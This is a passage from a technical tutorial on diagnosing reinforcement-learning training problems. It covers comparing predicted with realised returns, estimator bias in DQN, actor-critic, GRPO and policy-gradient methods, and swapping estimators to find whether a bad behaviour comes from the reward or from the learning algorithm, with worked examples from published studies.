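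The researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator, they fitted the weight on progress to 1,429 preferences for faster laps. Their method gave a weight of 7.0, and the usual method, which minimises a cross-entropy loss, gave 0.5. Agents trained on the two rewards had average best laps of 271 and 278 seconds, respectively. Both methods used the same preferences, so the difference came from the fitting procedure. Once the fitted weight is in the training code, though, it is part of the training reward, and the intended behaviour is scored with it in the same way as with a weight that a person chose.

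Preferences can mislead when people judge short clips instead of whole trajectories. Knox et al. (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, found that a model based on regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available, predicted people's choices better than the usual assumption that people favour the clip with more reward. For example, people may prefer a driver who brakes well in a bad situation to one who coasts along an empty road, even though the coasting earned more reward. That preference is not evidence against the reward, so it is safer to have people compare whole trajectories from a shared starting point.

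Direct scoring could also help explain a shortfall in these experiments. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on the new reward models had an average return of 1,011 under the environment's own reward, while agents trained directly on that reward had 2,540. The shortfall could come from the reward models or from the training on them. Anyone who has both sets of agents can run the better ones and add up their reward under the learned model. If they outscore the weaker agents there too, training on the learned reward fell short of its maximum. If they do not, the reward model ranks worse hopping at least as high as better hopping.

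## Comparing predicted returns with realised returns

A demonstration may outscore the trained policy because the agent's value estimates were wrong. A value function predicts the total future reward, so an investigator can check the estimates without a demonstration by running the policy, adding up the reward it collects and comparing that total with the prediction.

The predicted return is the value function's output Q̂(s, a) for a state and an action, and the realised return G is the total reward that the agent goes on to collect. The gap is the average difference over the N steps of the test:

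gap = (1/N) Σ [Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ]

The gap, predicted return minus realised return, is positive when the value function overestimates and negative when it underestimates. Any single return depends partly on chance, but this averages out over many episodes, so the average gap gives the value function's average error on the states the policy visits.

The gap between predicted and realised returns tests the estimates but not the reward. In the corridor with two exits, for example, the one-sample agent has the same gap under the good reward and the bad one.

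### Measuring the gap

1. Freeze the policy and the value function.
2. Run the policy from the task's usual starting states, choosing actions by the rule that the value function assumes.
3. Record the prediction for each state and action along the way.
4. After each episode, work backwards with Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ to get the return from every step, using the training reward.
5. Average the differences, and repeat the test on several independently trained agents.

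Q-learning estimates the value of the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, so the investigator should measure realised returns under that policy. If the random exploration used in training is left on, the agent will usually collect less reward, and the shortfall will look like overestimation. Some algorithms also build a bonus into the value function, such as soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions, and the realised return has to include that bonus too.

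The realised return must use the same discount as training, and the same reward clipping if there is any. If training clips rewards to between −1 and +1 and discounts by 0.99, the return can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so any prediction above 100 must be too high. The predictions aren't comparable with the on-screen score, which is undiscounted and unclipped and may run to thousands.

Time limits can make predicted returns exceed realised returns even when the value function is correct. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step and could walk forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect value function puts every state at 100. If the investigator stops each episode after 1,000 steps and counts only the rewards up to then, the realised return with k steps left is 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ). This averages 90.1 over the episode, so the perfect value function appears to overestimate by 9.9 on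 average.

If a time limit cuts an episode short, the investigator can correct the realised return by adding the discounted value prediction for the state where the episode stopped. Near the cut-off, the corrected return consists mostly of that prediction, so the comparison mostly tests the value function against itself. It is therefore safer to leave out the last few hundred steps as well. At a discount of 0.99, the added prediction has a weight below 0.005 for states at least 528 steps before the cut-off. If training treats the time limit as a real ending, the investigator should not add the prediction.

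Returns computed from steps in the same episode share most of their rewards, so a thousand of them give much less information than returns from a thousand separate episodes. Repeating the comparison across training runs helps separate bias from noise, but even a consistent gap between predicted and realised returns can come from too little training or a coding error.

### Double DQN on Atari

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared predicted and realised returns for DQN, the Atari program. At intervals during training they ran the agent for 125,000 steps and averaged its value estimates, which gave a curve. After training they ran the best policy from each run for several episodes, averaged the discounted return from every visited state, and drew the result as a horizontal line. Without bias, the curve would meet the line at the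 end of training.

DQN's curves ended well above their lines. It overestimated in all 49 games, though by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. The gap between curve and line may understate the overestimation in those two games, because the line shows the value of the best policy, while the curve ends with the estimate for the final policy, which was probably worse.

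Some other instability in training could cause both the falling scores and the rising estimates. To test this, van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the formula for the update. DQN keeps an older copy of its network and uses that copy both to pick the next action and to value it. Their variant, Double DQN, picks the action with the current network and values it with the older copy. Its estimates were much closer to the realised returns, and its training was much more stable. It scored 15,150 in Asterix, compared with 6,012 for DQN, and 5,204 in Wizard of Wor, compared with 3,393 for DQN. This is good evidence that overestimation caused the collapse in those two games.

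Overestimation does not always harm performance. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its returns. In the same results, Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, including Centipede, where it scored about half as much.

### A protocol that uses the same episodes

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) took the predictions and the returns from the same episodes, so both describe the same policy. They trained agents on 57 Atari games, usually with five seeds per game. After every 250,000 training steps, they ran the agent for 125,000 steps and used the completed episodes. They clipped and discounted the rewards as in training.

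During these tests the agent made a random move with probability 0.001. This randomness can prevent a greedy agent from getting stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball after losing one. A greedy agent that ranks another action highest at that moment would wait until the time limit. The measured return therefore differs slightly from the greedy policy's and is sometimes higher.

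Nagarajan and colleagues stopped episodes after 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play, and added the discounted prediction for the last state to the realised return. In the episodes they cut short, this prediction had a weight below 0.005 for over 98% of the steps. No episode reached the limit in 37 of the 57 games, and in four others only one or two episodes did across all the runs.

By this measure, Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Its two networks are not independent, because one is an older copy of the other. Deep Double Q-learning instead trains two value functions, as the original double Q-learning did, and acts on their average, so the test uses that average as the prediction. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games, scored higher in 47, and had a 31% higher aggregate score.

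Making the two value functions more independent reduced the estimates further but didn't keep improving play. In the standard version, the two functions share all the hidden layers of one network. A version with two entirely separate networks often underestimated returns, and its aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave those networks separate stores of experience, the estimates fell again and the agent played much worse. The changes also affected how well the networks learned, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the gap between predicted and realised returns.

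### Underestimation in a simulated robot

Many robot-control algorithms try to prevent overestimation by training two value functions, or critics, and learning from the lower estimate, but this can make the estimate too low. *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (He and Hou, 2020) shows that if the two critics have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is too low by σ/√π, about 0.56σ, on average.

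He and Hou then measured the gap between predicted and realised returns in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. For each of ten seeds, they ran 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps every 5,000 training steps. DDPG, which has one critic, greatly overestimated its returns early on, and its performance improved as the overestimation shrank. TD3, which learns from the lower of two critics, also overestimated at first but later underestimated for a long period. He and Hou attribute the early overestimation to the network giving high values to unexplored states because those resemble states it already values highly.

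He and Hou conclude that underestimation harms performance, but their results for Ant are weak evidence of this. Their method mixes the lower of two estimates with their average, and its predictions stayed close to the realised returns. Its final return was 2,868, against 2,742 for TD3 (standard deviations of 258 and 278 across the ten runs), a difference of about one standard error.

### Harmless gaps and harmful ones

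An agent chooses actions by comparing their predicted values, so an error that is the same for every action does not affect its choice. If the true values of two actions are 5 and 4 and the agent predicts 15 and 14, both predictions are 10 too high, but it still chooses the better action. If it predicts 4.4 and 4.6, the errors average zero, but it chooses the worse action.

The value function's error can be split accordingly:

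Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) + e(s, a)

Here c(s) is the part of the error shared by all actions in a state, and e(s, a) is the part that differs between actions. Only e(s, a) can change the ranking of actions in that state.

Bootstrapping can turn an error shared by all actions in a state into one that favours some actions over others. If two actions lead to different states, and the agent overvalues one state more than the other, the action leading to it gains an unearned advantage at the next update. Even an equal offset in every unfinished state can have this effect, because the offset doesn't apply to a finished episode, whose value is exactly zero. An agent that overvalues every unfinished state by 10 will tend to put off finishing.

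A policy can perform acceptably even when the value estimates behind it have large errors. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and five actions. The algorithms learned from estimated transition probabilities. Q-learning substantially overestimated values and double Q-learning substantially underestimated them, but both produced acceptable policies.

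In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) report both the mean and the standard deviation of the differences between predicted and realised returns, because an average can hide uneven errors. They divide both by the size of the average return so that results from different stages of training are comparable. They argue that the standard deviation matters as much as the mean.

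Chen and colleagues' results on Ant support this. Soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step performed poorly. Its average gap fluctuated during training and varied widely between seeds, and the gap had a high standard deviation within each run. Their method, which keeps ten value functions and learns from the lower estimate from two picked at random, learned much faster, with a small, nearly constant underestimate and a low standard deviation. When they took the minimum over too many value functions, the estimates became so low that the agent had difficulty learning.

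The standard deviation is still an indirect measure of harm. It includes the differences between actions that affect which action is chosen, but also differences between states and luck in individual returns. It also covers only the actions the policy took.

### Forcing the first action

The investigator can measure the harmful part of the error directly by trying the other actions. The investigator saves a state, forces the agent to take one action, and lets the frozen policy choose every action after that. The average return over many repeats estimates Q(s, a). The investigator does the same for each candidate action and compares the results with the critic's predictions. If the critic estimates only state values, the prediction for an action is the average of R + γV(s′).

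Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction with three corridors:

| First action | Predicted return | Average realised return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Corridor B | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Corridor C | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The robot takes corridor A. An ordinary measurement would show a gap of 4 at this junction but wouldn't cover the other corridors. The forced runs show that corridor B would have returned 1.5 more, so the error changed the robot's choice and reduced its reward. If corridor B had returned only 4.5, its gap would also have been 4, and corridor A would have been the right choice despite the overestimate.

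If the returns from corridors A and B each have a standard deviation of 3, the sample-size formula given earlier gives about 63 runs per corridor to detect a difference of 1.5. If the simulator allows it, using the same random events in both sets of runs usually reduces that number.

The check requires returning to exactly the same state. This is rarely possible with a physical robot, but it is easy in most simulators. It is also easy with a language model, because the state is the text so far. The investigator can append a different next token and let the model continue, but there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, so it is only practical to try the more likely ones.

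A forced action can also look worse than it is, because the old policy takes over again right afterwards. Suppose the boat race gave more reward for finishing than for circling the lagoon. If an investigator forces the boat out of the lagoon for one step, the policy steers it straight back. Leaving then appears to reduce the total reward slightly, even though a boat that kept going would earn more. The forced runs correctly measure the action's value under the current policy, but they cannot show that this policy is the best available. To test that, the investigator needs to compare the policy with a complete alternative behaviour, such as a demonstration.

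### States the agent did not visit

An agent can predict its returns accurately and still behave badly. The corridor agent that never tried going right predicts a return of −0.1 for going left and receives −0.1 on average, so the gap is zero even though it makes the worse choice. The comparison covers only the path the agent takes, so it gives no information about the value of leaving that path.

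The problem is harder when the environment changes after training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

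The agent had learned by an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts returns. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. The actor instead ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases.

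The actor had therefore learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", while the reward was for reaching the coin. On the training levels, moving right leads to both the wall and the coin, so a critic that values the wall can predict returns accurately, and the measured gap between predicted and realised returns could be close to zero. On a level with the coin elsewhere, the same critic would predict a high return at the wall, where the agent collects no reward.

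Measuring the gap on altered levels would reveal the critic's mistake but not explain the actor's behaviour. The permeable wall shows that overvaluing the wall is not why the agent runs right, although the high values there could suggest that it is. In Q-learning the values determine the actions, so a wrong ranking leads directly to a wrong choice. In an actor-critic method the critic influences the actor only through training, so the investigator has to check separately whether the actor's choices follow the critic's values.

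The gap between predicted and realised returns is therefore worth measuring on states that distinguish the possible explanations, such as levels with the coin in the middle, and reporting separately from results on ordinary states. More varied training can also remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents again ran past a moved coin, but agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. The replication covers only the agents' behaviour, not the disagreement between actor and critic.

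### Methods without a value function

GRPO has no critic, so it makes no prediction of the return. Each update does imply a prediction about improvement, though. The update raises a surrogate objective, a quantity computed from sampled answers that stands in for J. In its simplest form this is the average of

[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] · A(y),

where the old model wrote the answer y to the prompt x, and A(y) is the weight that the algorithm gives it. Suppose that A(y) is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The probability ratio converts an average over the old model's answers into an average over the new model's, so the expected value of the surrogate is exactly J(new) − J(old), leaving aside any penalty for drift. It is then a forecast of the gain in reward, and the investigator can check it.

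GRPO's surrogate differs from this simple form in that it divides each weight by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, computes the probability ratio for each token, and clips it. The surrogate can therefore rise while the average reward falls. Suppose an update raises a model's success rate from 95% to 97% on one prompt and lowers it from 50% to 47% on another. The average reward falls by 0.005. The standard deviations are about 0.22 and 0.5, so dividing by them turns the changes into about +0.09 and −0.06, which have a positive average.

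To run the check, the investigator saves the model before and after an update and draws new answers from both on the same training prompts. The realised improvement is the difference in average training reward, including any penalty. The investigator calculates the predicted improvement from the new answers drawn from the earlier model. Reusing the answers from the update would make the prediction too favourable, because the update was fitted to those particular answers.

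It helps to compute the prediction twice, once with GRPO's weights and clipping and once with the simple weights. If GRPO's surrogate rises while the simple prediction and the measured reward both fall, GRPO's adjustments are pushing the model the wrong way. If both predictions rise but the reward falls, the update may have been too large for the token-by-token ratios, which are accurate only for small changes. The investigator can test this by repeating the update with half the step size, which should halve the predicted gain but cut an error caused by too large a step to about a quarter.

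The comparison is difficult in practice mainly because one update changes the reward very little. By the earlier formula, with rewards of 0 or 1, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 answers from each model. Detecting a rise to 60% takes about 390, but achieving that rise may require many updates, and a single surrogate is unreliable over such a large change. The investigator can instead compute a prediction for each update, using new answers each time, and compare the sum of the predictions with the total change in reward.

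## Rerunning with an unbiased or exact estimator

A gap between predicted and realised returns shows that the agent's estimates are wrong, but the agent might have behaved the same way with correct ones. The investigator can test this with an estimator swap, which means retraining with a different formula for turning experience into values or gradients while keeping the same reward, data source and starting model. Van Hasselt and colleagues made such a swap when they replaced DQN's update with Double DQN's. In language-model training, the change can be as small as removing the division by answer length or switching off clipping.

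If the bad behaviour disappears when only the estimator changes, the reward alone did not cause it. If it persists when the agent learns from exact values, estimation error cannot explain it, so the objective itself favours it.

### Checking J as well as the behaviour

A reward can favour a behaviour that disappears after a swap of estimators, because the new estimator may be worse at finding it. In the corridor with two exits, replacing the one-sample maximum with the double estimator roughly halves the share of runs that go left, whether the actions at B have a mean reward of −0.1 or +0.1. The reward favours going left only in the second case.

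The change in J distinguishes the two cases. With the −0.1 reward, average J across runs rises from −0.0998 to −0.046, so the old estimator was keeping the agent from a better policy. With the +0.1 reward, average J falls from 0.09996 to 0.054, so the new estimator is the weaker optimiser, and a stronger one would bring the behaviour back. Reporting only how often the behaviour occurs would lead an investigator to the same conclusion in both experiments.

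If the reward is bad, an unbiased estimator also gives, on average, the gradient of that bad reward. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that learn from a reward model instead of the true reward. When the model's errors average zero, they leave REINFORCE's average gradient unchanged and add noise that more trajectories reduce. Systematic errors can shift the average gradient, and more trajectories do not remove that shift. Because the model supplies the training reward, a systematic error in it is a fault in the reward, and changing the estimator will not fix it.

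### How strong the replacement is

Rerunning with a less biased estimator is the weakest test. If the behaviour disappears and J rises, the old estimator probably contributed to it. If the behaviour persists, the remaining bias may be enough to sustain it. Double DQN, for example, still overestimated its returns in almost every Atari game.

An unbiased estimator such as REINFORCE, or its leave-one-out version RLOO, gives a stronger test. If the behaviour persists across repeated runs, it does not depend on estimator bias, but noise, poor exploration or too little training could still cause it. The estimator is unbiased only on fresh samples, so reusing each batch for several updates brings some bias back.

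Exact computation also removes the noise, but the result depends on what is computed exactly. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for J, so any behaviour that persists in that policy is optimal or tied for optimal. An exact gradient gives only the best direction for the next small step. In the corridor with the −0.1 reward, suppose the policy starts with a 1% chance of going right. The gradient is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.001, which is 25 times smaller than at even odds. With a step size of 1, the agent needs roughly 1,100 exact updates before it goes right half the time. Someone who stopped training after 500 would see the agent still mostly going left despite the exact gradient, and might wrongly blame the reward.

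### Exact computation in small problems

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used exact computation to separate several sources of error in Q-learning. They ran three algorithms, each with a different degree of approximation, on eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including grid worlds and simplified versions of two standard control tasks.

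Exact-FQI uses the known rules of the environment to compute the target r + γE[V(s′)] for every state and action, then fits a neural network to all the targets. Sampled-FQI does the same with a limited number of sampled transitions. Replay-FQI draws its samples from a store of past experience, which makes it very similar to DQN.

Exact-FQI computes its targets exactly, but it still fits a network to them and bootstraps from that network's output. Fu and colleagues measured the resulting error by comparing its solution with the best approximation of the true values that the same network could represent. With small networks, the gap was often large. They suggest this is because the network has to represent every intermediate estimate as well as the final answer. To remove this error too, the investigator has to replace the network with a table with one entry per state and action. The algorithm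 then becomes ordinary dynamic programming, which converges to the true optimal values.

The same sequence can locate the cause of a bad behaviour. The investigator builds a small version of the task with the same reward and solves it with a table. If the solution contains the behaviour, the objective favours it. If the behaviour first appears when a network replaces the table, it comes from approximation and bootstrapping. If it first appears with sampled data, it comes from the sampling.

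Fu and colleagues also show how poorly an agent can perform even when the reward is good. With a replay store and a network of two 64-unit layers, their agents earned on average 23% of the optimal policy's return. Concentrating the sampling on stored transitions with large errors raised this to 51%, with the reward unchanged. Researchers often attribute such shortfalls to instability from a moving target, meaning that the algorithm fits its estimates to other estimates that keep changing. On its own, slowing the target down helped only the two smallest networks, and only slightly.

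A small version of a task may leave out whatever made the reward exploitable. A grid-world boat race without reappearing targets would have a sound reward, and the exact solution would finish the race. The investigator should therefore check that the bad behaviour is possible in the small version, and score it there, before concluding anything from its absence in the exact solution.

### Selecting answers without a gradient

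Language models are too large for exact computation, but best-of-n selection can apply the training reward without a gradient. The investigator samples n answers to each prompt from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest training reward. Because the model isn't trained, no learning algorithm can have shaped the selected answers.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain an invented citation. If invented citations don't affect the reward, about 5% of best-of-n winners will contain one, whatever n is. If answers with invented citations always score higher than those without, the best of 16 answers will contain one whenever any of the 16 does, which happens 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% of the time. A share well above 5% is therefore good evidence that the reward is higher for answers with invented citations. If the share stays near 5% but a trained model invents citations in most of its answers,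 the training algorithm becomes a more likely cause.

Best-of-n can only select from what the starting model already writes, so it may miss a loophole that training discovers later. The drift it can produce is small. If no two answers tie, the drift, measured by the same average log-ratio as the penalty on leaving the reference model, is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Matching a trained policy whose drift is 20 would take more than a billion answers per prompt. The fairest comparison is with an early checkpoint of the trained model that has drifted about as far as the selected answers. With rewards of 0 or 1, most winners tie, and a larger n soon makes no difference.

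### Scale, rotation and variance

For policy-gradient methods, an investigator can ask more precisely what is wrong with an estimator. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a gradient estimate into three parts. Let g be the true gradient, û the estimate from one batch, and u the average of û over many batches. Then

E‖û − g‖² = (α − 1)²‖g‖² + ‖r‖² + E‖û − u‖².

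Here α = ⟨u, g⟩/‖g‖² is the component of the average estimate u along the true gradient g, in units of ‖g‖, and r = u − αg is the part of u perpendicular to g. The three terms are the scale error, the rotation error and the variance. For example, if g = (3, 4) and u = (5, 5), then α = 35/25 = 1.4 and r = (0.8, −0.6). The scale error is (1.4 − 1)² × 25 = 4 and the rotation error is ‖r‖² = 1. They add up to 5, the squared distance between u and g.

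If the estimator is wrong only in scale, then u = αg, and an update with step size η moves the parameters by ηαg. A correct estimator with step size ηα would make the same move. As long as α is positive and constant, the error changes only the speed of learning, and adjusting the step size cancels it.

A common baseline has this kind of error. Suppose a method samples G answers to a prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward Rᵢ. The mean includes the answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the answer and the earlier proof that baselines are harmless doesn't apply. Separating Rᵢ from the others gives

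Rᵢ − (1/G)Σⱼ Rⱼ = [(G − 1)/G] · (Rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards).

The bracketed term on the right is RLOO's weight, which gives an unbiased gradient. The expected gradient with the ordinary group mean is therefore (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. With eight answers per prompt (G = 8), it points in the right direction but is 12.5% too short.

A scale error is not harmless if it affects only part of the objective. If the program adds the penalty on drift as a separate term, the group mean multiplies the reward's gradient by 7/8 but leaves the penalty's gradient unchanged, making the penalty about 14% stronger relative to the reward. Kim and Barke simulated larger errors, with α between 1/16 and 64, in a problem small enough that they could compute the gradients exactly. When α was above 1, the true objective peaked after about 70 updates and then fell, while the distorted objective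 that the updates followed kept rising. Retuning the learning rate cannot fix this, because it scales the reward and penalty gradients equally.

Scale errors that differ between prompts can change the direction of the overall gradient. Kim and Barke point out that GRPO has this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Suppose a model succeeds on one prompt 95% of the time and on another 50% of the time, and each success rate has its own parameter. The true gradient is proportional to (0.0475, 0.25). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (0.22, 0.5), which points about 13 degrees away. Both success rates still rise in this example, so the change in direction affects only the path training takes. It can affect the outcome when the prompts share parameters and improving one makes the other worse.

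Kim and Barke give an example where rotation changes what the model learns. They study "enriched" training, in which the model learns from answers that a different policy wrote, such as a copy of the model that has seen a hint. Without a correction, each answer counts in proportion to how much more often the other policy writes it than the model does, which has the same effect as changing its reward. In their simulation, some answers earned 1 and others earned 0.5, and the other policy favoured the 0.5 answers. These effectively earned 2.15, while the answers worth 1 effectively earned 0.46. Training with the uncorrected gradient settled at a reward of 0.5, while training with the true gradient went on to the answers worth 1. They gave every update the same length, so speed cannot explain the difference. Someone who saw only the final model would reasonably suspect a reward that overvalued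 the worse answers.

### Comparing gradients on a saved batch

Rerunning a large model's training in full takes a lot of compute. Much of the question concerns the direction of the updates, which an investigator can measure without training a model.

1. Save the model at several points: at the start, when the bad behaviour begins to spread, and late in the run.
2. At each point, draw a large set of fresh answers to the training prompts and score them with the training reward.
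3. Compute a reference gradient from the whole set with an unbiased estimator such as RLOO.
4. Divide the same answers into batches of the usual size, apply the suspect estimator to each, and average the results.
5. Estimate α and r, with their uncertainty across batches.

Using the same answers for both estimators cancels much of the noise in the difference between them, but their lengths and angles remain noisy and can be misleading in models with billions of parameters. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the noise from a single answer has length 100. After averaging 10,000 answers, the noise still has length 1. Two such averages from separate answers would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, even with the same unbiased estimator. A cosine of 0.5 between the suspect gradient and the reference would therefore be no evidence of rotation. Each average would need about a million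 answers to raise the cosine to 0.99.

The investigator can correct for this by splitting the reference answers in half, computing a gradient from each half, ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, and computing the suspect gradient û from other answers. Then ⟨ĝ₁, ĝ₂⟩ estimates ‖g‖² without being inflated by noise, as the squared length of a single gradient estimate would be, and ⟨û, ĝ₁⟩/⟨ĝ₁, ĝ₂⟩ estimates α. If ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ are barely aligned, the reference set is too small.

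Often the investigator only needs to measure how strongly the updates push the model towards one behaviour. Let B be the share of answers that flatter the user. The investigator can estimate ∇B by applying REINFORCE with flattery as the reward. The inner product ⟨û, ∇B⟩ is then the rate at which the suspect estimator's updates increase flattery. If it is clearly positive, but the same product with the reference gradient is zero or negative, the estimator is promoting flattery that the objective does not support at that point in training.

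The saved batch has to reproduce the conditions in which the bias arises. On the first update after sampling, the old and new policies are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. To measure clipping's effect, the investigator has to replay later updates on the same answers. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's gradient can also change the update's direction, so comparing the final parameter changes is useful too. These comparisons still describe only one point in training. A small difference in direction might build up over thousands of updates or have no lasting effect, and only a rerun can show which.

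### What else changes in a rerun

Replacing a biased estimator with an unbiased one usually increases the noise, which can cause failures of its own. Kim and Barke tested this with two unbiased versions of REINFORCE that had identical expected updates. The first was trained on the model's own answers. The second was trained on answers from a policy that almost never wrote the best ones, and it multiplied their weight by roughly 20,000 when they appeared. With batches of 16, more than 80% of the second version's 256 runs failed to reach a reward of 0.9, and with batches of 256, 5.5% still failed. Every run of the first version succeeded. To control for the noise, an investigator can increase the new estimator's batch size until its gradients vary no more than the old estimator's did, or add zero-mean noise to the old estimator. If adding noise also removes the bad behaviour, the new estimator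 may have removed it through noise rather than lower bias.

The new estimator may also take longer or shorter steps than the old one. The investigator can set the lengths equal, as Kim and Barke did, or try a range of learning rates. A learning rate tuned for the old estimator puts the new one at a disadvantage, so the investigator should try the same number of settings for each and choose between them by J, in runs separate from the final comparison. Choosing the setting that most reduces the bad behaviour would favour the expected answer.

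Some runs become unstable and collapse. A collapsed run may not show the unwanted behavior, so it can look like a success. For example, a robot that has learned to stay motionless on the ground doesn't fall over, and a language model that produces gibberish doesn't flatter anyone. The report should give J for every run and count collapsed runs separately, not as successes.

Runs also differ in how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of its answers after drifting by 20 under the old estimator, and in 12% after drifting by 8 under the new one. If the old run was also at 12% when its drift was 8, the new estimator has only slowed training. Plotting the behaviour against drift, and again against J, shows this.

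The ranking can also change during training, so a run stopped early can give the opposite result. Kim and Barke trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 500 mathematics problems that it initially solved about 2% of the time. Models that learned from hinted answers were behind a model trained without hints for the first 250 updates but ahead by update 500, though the final lead of the version with corrected gradients was within the noise.

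A few seeds are rarely enough to show that changing the estimator made a difference. If the behaviour appears in all three runs with the old estimator and in none of three with the new one, Fisher's exact test still gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. The same perfect split gives 0.03 with four runs of each and 0.008 with five. Imperfect splits need more runs to reach the same p-values.

### Robots that did worse without the bias

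In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which removing a bias lowered the reward. They taught simulated robots to move while trying to limit falls during training. Whenever a robot left a region of safe heights and tilts, a separate recovery controller took over and tried to steady it. The usual update treats the controller's actions as if the agent had chosen them, which biases the gradient.

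Their unbiased estimator includes ∇ln π only for the steps where the agent was in control, and multiplies it by the return of the whole episode. The controller's choices do not depend on the agent's parameters, so their probabilities drop out of the gradient, just as the environment's do in REINFORCE. The full method also calculates the value of a recovery from what happened instead of relying on the critic, and trains the agent to imitate successful recoveries.

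| Version | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: falls | Ant: reward | Ant: falls | Go1: reward | Go1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased update | 4,884 | 165 | 1,364 | 4,505 | 6,004 | 2,844 |
| Bias removed | 1,982 | 306 | 222 | 50,011 | 4,374 | 972 |
| Bias removed, calculated recovery value | 3,870 | 73 | 174 | 35,481 | 4,473 | 926 |
| Full method | 3,855 | 15 | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

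HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner confined to a plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The biased update earned more reward than the full method on HalfCheetah and Go1, but with it HalfCheetah fell 11 times as often, Ant 5.2 times as often and Go1 3.4 times as often.

The full method differs from the biased update in three ways, so those ratios don't measure the effect of the bias alone. The second row shows what happens when only the bias is removed. Reward fell on all three robots, and HalfCheetah's reward of 1,982 was its lowest under any version. Falls dropped by about two thirds on Go1, rose elevenfold on Ant, and nearly doubled on HalfCheetah, where runs varied too much to be sure of the direction. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that the unbiased gradient ignores every recovery step, which leaves the agent with little to learn from near the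 edge of the safe region. On Ant, most of the improvement came with imitation, which is itself a deliberate bias.

The table also mixes averages over five and ten runs. The version with the calculated recovery value earned 3,870 on HalfCheetah over five runs, but 2,608 in a separate set of ten. The reported reward is the ordinary task reward, not J, whereas the training signal was zero during recoveries. The falls occurred during training, so they reflect behaviour during learning more than the behaviour of the finished policy. In tests of finished Ant policies without the recovery controller, those from the full method earned 3,124 with 90 falls, and those from the next-best version earned 1,215 with 460.

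The results depend heavily on which formula "biased" refers to. The biased update in the table uses the probability of the action the agent proposed. The researchers also tried using the probability of the controller's action, in versions that kept either the calculated recovery value or the imitation. These runs mostly collapsed because the agent's policy gave the controller's actions extremely low probability, which made the probability ratios explode. With the calculated recovery value, average falls on Go1 were about 117,000, against 1,400 for the matching unbiased version. On HalfCheetah, nine of ten such runs ended with negative returns, and some had few falls only because the robot hardly moved. Removing the bias thus greatly improved one version and harmed the other, which is a reason to test changes in combination, as in a factorial design.

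### An unbiased method with a biased program

Swapping estimators can also go wrong when the program doesn't compute the published formula. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated several methods whose inventors credited their success to greatly reducing variance without adding bias. The methods subtract a baseline φ(s, a) that depends on the action as well as the state. Subtracting it would normally change the average gradient, so the methods add back a correction, ∇E[φ(s, a)].

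Tucker and colleagues first drew repeated samples at several stages of training on simulated robots and split the gradient's variance into parts due to the states visited, the actions chosen and the events that followed. Making the baseline depend on the action can reduce only the part due to actions. With learned baselines, the action-dependent ones reduced the variance barely more than ordinary ones did. The reported improvements therefore needed another explanation, and the researchers looked for it in the published code.

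The program for one method, Q-Prop, computed

ĝ = (1/σ̂)(Â − φ − μ̂)∇ln π + ∇E[φ],

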